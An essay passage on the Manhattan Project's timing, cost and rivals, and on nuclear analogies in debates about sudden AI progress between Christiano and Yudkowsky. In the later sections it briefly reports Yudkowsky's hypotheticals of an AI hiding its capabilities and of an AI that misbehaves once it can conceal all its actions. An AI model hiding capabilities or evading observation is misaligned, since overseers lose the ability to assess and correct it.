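The MAUD report pushed both the United States and the Soviet Union toward a bomb. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build one, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Soviet intelligence also got a copy of the report, which Holloway believes almost certainly came from John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies. The report and news of a German project made Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear research in 1942, while German armies were still advancing into his country, according to The New York Review of Books.

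Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans early that year, according to a scholarly review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Stalin reluctantly agreed to a small project and turned it into a crash program only after Hiroshima, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the same book.

The Americans also influenced how the Soviet Union made its bomb. Soviet scientists had considered only reactors that mixed uranium evenly with a moderator (the material that slows neutrons), and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium. According to Ord, spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on reactors with natural uranium. Soviet scientists then almost immediately found the right arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced within the moderator. They also learned from spies in the United States that plutonium could be used in a bomb, and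 they used it in their first one.

Britain's decision of January 1947 was partly a response to the Americans too. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, won the argument by telling his colleagues that Britain couldn't accept an American monopoly.

The dates of the first American, Soviet and British tests (1945, 1949 and 1952) are not independent. If the American program had been slower, the Soviet and British ones would probably have been slower too. Comparing a later American date with the actual Soviet date therefore overstates the Soviet Union's chance of getting the bomb first.

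### Who could have overtaken a smaller American program

An American program the size of Britain's postwar one might have tested a bomb between March 1948 and October 1951. The Soviet Union actually tested its first bomb within that period, but in this scenario it would have had less to steal and no Hiroshima to prompt it.

One way to judge America's rivals is to work backward from the earliest and latest American dates to find when each rival had to be fully committed. The table subtracts the actual Soviet and British build times, each extended by six months to two years to allow, as before, for lost American knowledge.

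| Rival | Build time without American help | Latest commitment to beat March 1948 | Latest commitment to beat October 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4½ to 6 years | March 1942 to September 1943 | October 1945 to April 1947 |
| Britain | 6¼ to 7¾ years | June 1940 to December 1941 | January 1944 to July 1945 |

**The Soviet Union** had no realistic chance of beating the earlier date, since in 1943 its project had only about 50 people and a couple of tons of uranium. To beat the later date, Stalin would have had to commit fully within about two years of the end of the war, without having seen an atomic bomb work. That's possible, because his spies would have told him about the American plants, and a slower American program would have given them more time to gather information. But he had known about the American and British work since 1942 and still kept his own project small until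 August 1945.

**Britain** had a few advantages that the table leaves out. Without a big American project to join, it would have kept the roughly 30 scientists it sent to Los Alamos, almost a third of whom led research groups there. But even to beat the later American date, it would have had to start building during the war or just as it ended, when it was desperately short of men and materials. British scientists had also wrongly rejected graphite as a moderator until the Americans corrected them. And Britain might not have built a bomb at all, since an open political debate after the war could easily have ended in a decision against one, according to the London Review of Books' *Churchill's Bomb*, another review of Farmelo's book.

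The United States would probably still have built the bomb first. It had undamaged industry, and together with Britain it controlled most of the world's rich uranium ore. It could also have sped up if it noticed a rival making progress. By Ord's figures, the actual project took only 0.4 percent of the American economy in its most expensive year, and its total cost equaled nine days of American war spending. No other country could have increased its effort so easily. But the Americans might not have noticed a rival in time, since their later forecasts predicted the Soviet bomb years later than it came.

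With a smaller budget, the United States would probably still have had the bomb first, only later. The more plausible exception is the Soviet Union, which might have been first if the American program had been very slow and Stalin had acted unusually quickly.

### Whether the Americans would have started in time

All of this assumes that the United States committed itself in 1942. But Wellerstein argues that without the British push of 1941, it would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. The head of the American uranium committee had filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists, and Oliphant made sure they heard about it. In late 1941 Bush, Lawrence and Arthur Compton took control of the uranium work from the old committee, and by late 1942 it had become a real bomb program. Wellerstein gives Einstein's letter to Roosevelt much less credit, because the committee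 that followed it mostly produced reports.

Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb with or without British support. This appears to contradict Wellerstein, but both could be right. Germany never started a bomb program, so the United States could have beaten it without having a bomb by 1945. Lee's conclusion also rests mainly on the small British team at Los Alamos, whereas Wellerstein's argument concerns the decision to begin.

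Lee notes that the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 also focused American attention and sped up the nuclear work, so the Americans might have taken the bomb seriously fairly soon even without Oliphant. This weakens Wellerstein's case a little. But the bomb was ready so close to the end of the war that losing a few months in 1941 could have meant missing it. Wellerstein's claim about the summer of 1945 is therefore quite safe, though it doesn't imply that another country would have built the bomb first.

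### If nobody had hurried

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay written to warn people working on AI, Haydn Belfield argues that the Americans were racing against nobody. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. But Germany decided against a crash program in 1942, partly because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years and partly because it needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious wartime program. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought the bomb forward by about a decade, and doubts that the United States would have made such an effort without the war.

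In the discussion under the essay, one reader objected that this was hindsight, and that the scientists had to weigh the chance of Hitler getting the bomb first. Belfield agreed that the scientists' early decisions were defensible. Another reader suggested that if the United States had not taken the lead, the Soviet Union might eventually have built the bomb first and used it to expand its empire. In a 2022 follow-up article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and a co-author also granted that not every crash program is a mistake.

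Belfield replied to another reader that countries would naturally not have hurried, because Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all saw that a bomb would cost a huge amount and probably come too late to affect the war. This explanation fits Germany well but Britain less well, because Churchill had approved a bomb at the highest priority but lacked the means to build it.

The reason for waiting would also no longer have applied in peacetime. A bomb that came too late for the Second World War could still be ready for the next one, as the MAUD Committee had pointed out in 1941. If no government had committed itself to building a bomb during the war, a decade's delay is plausible, but only if the United States and the Soviet Union both held back as they became enemies. Once either began building plants, the other would probably have found out and followed.

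In such a world, the first country might not have had the bomb to itself for long. The Americans had a four-year monopoly partly because Stalin waited until Hiroshima to commit to a major bomb program. If he had learned of a slow American program while its plants were still being built, he could have committed years before any bomb exploded.

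## Explaining why the spending and the jump came together

The United States spent about two billion dollars on the atomic bomb and got the largest jump in the history of explosives within the same three years. If physics set the size of that jump, something else has to explain why the money arrived with it. Grace offered several guesses:

- The power people expected from the bomb may have made it worth an enormous sum.
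- There may have been no small, cheap version for a government to buy instead.
- The war may have made the United States willing to pay far more for speed.
- Physicists may simply have discovered fission just before a huge war by chance.

These can all be true together, and Grace leaned toward a mixture. The best way to test them is to look at what Roosevelt knew when he approved the money.

### What Roosevelt heard in 1941 and 1942

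On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace what the British had concluded about the bomb. He warned them that the conclusions rested on calculations and a little laboratory work. The table gives the MAUD Committee's figures for that meeting and Bush's reports for the two later dates.

| | Power | Cost | Date | Roosevelt's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | Damage equal to 1,800 tons of TNT | $20 million for a separation plant | End of 1943 | Faster research, but no plants without his approval |
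| March 1942 | Greater than Bush had thought in October | No total, but contracts of $2.6 million | 1944, with every effort | Push on, with due regard to time |
| December 1942 | Each bomb to need 15 to 25 kg of material, up from 5 to 10 | $400 million in total | Probably by mid-1945 | Full-scale plants |

Over those fourteen months, the expected cost of a gaseous diffusion plant rose from $20 million to $150 million, and the expected date of the bomb slipped by about a year and a half. But Roosevelt's commitment grew. Bush had told him in March that the weapon might decide the war, and that it would be very serious if the enemy got it first.

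### Expected power and the missing small version

The American government had known about fission since 1939 but spent very little on it until 1941. The MAUD report then described a bomb small enough for a plane to carry and powerful enough to replace a large air raid. Roosevelt decided to speed up the work two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, so a forecast of the bomb's power was already attracting money before the United States was at war. (He was rearming by then, so the war in Europe surely had some influence.)

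Later programs also support this explanation. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all paid for production plants after World War II. According to a Brookings account cited by AI Impacts, by 1950 American officials considered nuclear weapons especially cost-effective and adopted them for that reason. Brookings added that nobody had ever validated this belief.

A bomb's expected power wasn't enough to make a government start a crash program, though, since Germany decided against one. A government also had to believe that it could finish in time and had workers to spare.

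Grace's second explanation is that governments had no cheap, weak bomb to choose instead. A weak bomb needed nearly the same plants as a strong one. She compared the bomb to toothpaste that comes only in a large bucket. Suppose the bucket costs $20 and is worth $30 to a shopper, who therefore buys it. If the shop also sells a $2 tube worth $15 to the same shopper, the tube is the better buy, because the bucket offers only $15 of extra value for $18 of extra money. Similarly, a government that could have had a weak bomb cheaply might have stopped at some intermediate amount.

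This probably explains why nobody set out to build feeble bombs. It doesn't explain the two billion dollars very well, because Roosevelt never saw that price. He approved the money in stages, starting with $6,000, and the plan he approved in December 1942 was expected to cost less than a quarter of the final total. The government could also have spent less by backing one route at a lower priority and, with luck, still have got the same bomb some years later.

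Grace noticed another problem with her explanation. If the war made even the best weapons worth their price, the United States might have bought the bucket with small tubes on the next shelf.

She also asked why no government had to save up for a bomb. The United States began building one almost as soon as it believed a bomb was feasible, though if only a very large sum would produce one, governments might be expected to know about the possibility for decades before they could afford it. Her answer was that physicists discovered fission after a bomb had already become worth its cost. That makes the episode look more sudden, because there was no long period of knowing about the bomb and waiting for it to become affordable.

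### The price of speed

The war's effect on spending is easier to see. In his reply of March 1942, Roosevelt stressed urgency, and the project's managers then skipped pilot plants and built plants for several routes to a bomb at once. Grace pointed out that paying for speed would also explain why the Manhattan Project cost so much more than other countries' later programs.

She went further and suggested that the United States kept paying to bring the bomb forward until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. This would explain why the first atomic bombs delivered explosive power at a fairly ordinary price. It would also connect the bomb's power to its cost, because a weapon that would otherwise be far more cost-effective than older ones allows a lot of extra spending on speed before it loses that advantage.

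A rough calculation shows how the plan might have looked in 1942. Oppenheimer's later figure of $10 a pound for delivered explosive comes to $20,000 a ton. At that price, a bomb that did the damage of 1,800 tons of TNT was worth

1,800 × $20,000 = $36 million.

A program costing $400 million would then have paid for itself after about eleven bombs, or a little under a year at the planned rate of one a month. That was a reasonable purchase for a country expecting a long war.

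But the program cost about four and a half times as much as planned, and each bomb released about eleven times the energy of 1,800 tons of TNT. Nobody stopped the project when it passed the point where it had seemed worthwhile. The final price per ton was close to the ordinary one largely because two big forecasting errors offset each other. So the war explains why the United States paid extra for speed, but I doubt anyone weighed the cost as carefully as Grace's theory suggests.

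### A discovery nine months before the war

Grace was left with one coincidence: Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the largest war in history began in September 1939. She couldn't see how the two were related.

The timing was a coincidence, but not a very improbable one. The two world wars took up about ten of the first fifty years of the twentieth century, so a discovery made at a random date in that period had a fair chance of falling during one of them or shortly before. Rich industrial countries with large laboratories were also the countries able to fight such wars. This helps explain why the discovery and the war happened in the same half-century, but not why they happened within a year of each other.

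The timing could easily have been different. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and almost certainly split some of it without realizing it. If he had understood his results, physicists would have had five years before the war to study fission. Governments might then have entered the war with reactors already running, or with a firm and discouraging estimate of what a bomb would cost.

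The most plausible account combines three of Grace's explanations. The bomb's expected power attracted the money, the war greatly increased the amount, and the discovery happened to come just before the war. The absence of cheap, weak bombs also contributed by removing one alternative. This account could hold even if the money did not make the bomb powerful.

### Two nuclear analogies for AI

People who expect sudden progress in AI draw two analogies to nuclear weapons, and Grace warned against confusing them. One is to the speed of a chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium. The other is to the jump in explosive power per mass between the weapons of 1944 and those of 1945.

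In the chain-reaction analogy, AI improves slowly under human direction until it reaches critical mass, the point where it is good enough to improve itself and each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2021 with *k*, the number of new fissions per fission. When *k* is 0.999, one fission leads to about

1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

fissions in total before the reaction dies out. When *k* is 1.001, the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong after 10,000 generations and is still growing. A change of 0.2 percent in *k* makes all the difference.

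However, crossing the threshold doesn't have to be explosive. In Fermi's pile of December 1942, *k* rose to only about 1.0006 and the power doubled roughly every two minutes. Fermi shut the pile down at about half a watt. People can control the reaction when *k* is barely above 1 because a small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late, which slows it down. How fast AI could improve itself would similarly depend on how far it was past the threshold and how long each round took. If every round needed months of experiments and a new data center, early growth would be fairly slow.

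The jump in power per mass came instead from the move to a far more concentrated source of energy. AI could therefore improve itself rapidly without any such untapped source, and a new kind of AI could be a huge advance even if it never improved itself, so evidence for one possibility is not evidence for the other.

The bomb is also an awkward example for a third argument. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) lists reasons why some observers expect a massive jump in AI: software seems open to groundbreaking insights, and people can use a new algorithm without building factories. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money building factories, so it provides little evidence about how quickly an idea can spread when it doesn't need them.

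### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden progress

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks progress is usually gradual because whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and it would still have been useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his forecast in terms of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and gives a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

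Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the historical pattern. In a discussion of his debate with Yudkowsky, he allowed that a new technology may have to be much better than its predecessors from the start if its fixed cost is a significant share of national income. This applies only if nobody can reduce the fixed cost by accepting a higher cost per unit.

The Manhattan Project fits that exception only loosely. Its total cost was roughly 1 percent of American output in 1943. That's a lot for one weapon, but a plutonium program alone would have cost less than half as much. A government could also have built smaller plants and waited longer for enough material. The fixed cost explains why private companies and small countries weren't making atomic bombs in 1940. The bomb's great power for its weight came from fission and would have existed even if the plants had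 been cheap.

Yudkowsky thinks the bomb is a good model for AI. In his view, a country goes from having no nuclear bomb to having one that changes the world, with no slightly worse bomb in between as a warning. Similarly, he sees the Wright brothers' airplane as the first machine to get everything right at once, rather than a larger version of one that nearly flew. He expects the first truly transformative AI to come from a similar discovery.

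This somewhat oversimplifies the bomb, because a fizzle could have been far weaker than the actual bombs. But Yudkowsky is right that a nearly complete version of a technology can be almost worthless, since Fermi's pile had no military use.

Christiano also has a point, because the people paying for the bomb saw it coming. Bush briefed Roosevelt nearly four years before Hiroshima. The public had no warning because the project was secret. Progress on AI could be just as deceptive, and Astral Codex Ten describes two reasons Yudkowsky gives: regulations could keep useful systems off the market, and an AI with bad intentions could hide its capabilities. Economic statistics might then show very little until it was too late.

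The two men disagreed much less about what would happen in the next few years. In 2021 they discussed Codex, an early OpenAI program for writing computer code. Christiano thought it was still almost useless and would become more valuable at a fairly steady rate. Coding assistants have improved through many releases, and by 2025 many programmers used them every day. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had said he would have little right to be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap. World output has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, so that test remains open.

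Astral Codex Ten complained that both sides kept trading historical comparisons, with Christiano choosing slow examples and Yudkowsky fast ones. Counting cases systematically helps a little. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reported five events that clearly put a trend between ten years and a century ahead, besides the ten larger jumps. Sudden progress is therefore uncommon but not unique to the bomb. The count still can't show whether AI is one of the exceptions.

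### What a surge of spending on AI would mean

AI now receives a larger share of the American economy than the atomic bomb did. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of national output in its most expensive year. The same share of an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy in 2025, is

0.004 × $30 trillion = $120 billion.

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300 billion on capital investments, much of it for AI data centers. The total also includes things like warehouses, and some of the money went abroad. Even if only half of it was for AI, these four companies alone exceeded the wartime share.

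The increase has been much less abrupt, though. The four companies invested roughly two to three times as much in 2025 as in 2022, whereas spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold between one three-year period and the next. AI companies also sell what they have at each stage. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell or use until it was finished, so it couldn't have grown by making slightly better products every year.

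What a surge of spending implies for AI depends on why the money arrived in the case of the bomb.

| Why the money came with the jump | What a surge of spending on AI would then mean |
|---|---|
| The expected power attracted it | Investors expect something very valuable, and the surge is only as informative as their forecasts |
| No small version was for sale | Jumps are most likely in abilities that need one huge outlay before they work at all |
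| The war made speed worth more | Competition brings new abilities forward, at a rising cost for each month saved |
| The discovery came just before the war by chance | The spending gives no reason to expect a jump |

Under all four explanations, spending either affects when a jump happens or reflects what people expect, but it doesn't make the jump larger. Spending could enlarge a jump in AI only if Korzekwa is right that wartime effort made the first bomb unusually good.

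The first explanation may fit AI less well. Bush's scientific advisers could calculate the energy in a kilogram of uranium, and their forecasts of its power were accurate to within about a factor of ten. AI investors are forecasting profits, which are much harder to calculate, and they could be badly wrong in either direction.

### What would count as a gap in AI

If physics set the size of the jump, the bomb shows that progress can be sudden where there is a natural gap, in this case the empty range between chemical and nuclear energy. It was also difficult to build a feeble nuclear bomb. A similar argument about AI needs an equivalent of each: a much more powerful way of thinking that present systems don't use, and a reason why a system couldn't start by using it slightly.

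Yudkowsky's best candidate is general intelligence, and his main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships. AI could similarly go through many ordinary improvements and then one with far greater effects.

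Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at technology, so evolution had left easy improvements unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that has excellent products but no sales department, and whose sales soar once it opens one. AI companies are looking for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements early and in small steps.

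There were also many intermediate stages between chimpanzees and humans, over about seven million years. But even that could be fast by the standards of AI. If the 500 million years since early animals correspond to the 67 years from the first AI conference, in 1955 by Astral Codex Ten's dating, to 2022, seven million years correspond to

7 ÷ 500 × 67 ≈ 0.9 years.

As Astral Codex Ten says, that scale shouldn't be taken literally. But it does show that a process can have many intermediate stages and still leave people very little time to respond.

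The choice of measure matters as much for AI as it did for explosives. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper, and when it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Progress is steady, and the jump appears only in what the AI can do for people or to them. In Yudkowsky's more worrying example, an AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions would have good reason to behave, but one that could hide all of them might not, so a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behavior.

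By contrast, researchers can train AI systems of almost any size, and smaller ones can usually do at least part of what larger ones do. Nobody has found an empty range in AI like the one between hydrogen and tritium.

That absence is only moderately reassuring. Early in 1938 nobody could have pointed to fission either, although physicists had known for decades from radioactivity that atoms held enormous energy. They just hadn't found a way to release it quickly. The human brain may be a similar clue for AI, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns many things from far fewer examples than today's systems need. It shows that much more efficient designs are possible, but engineers might still approach that efficiency gradually.
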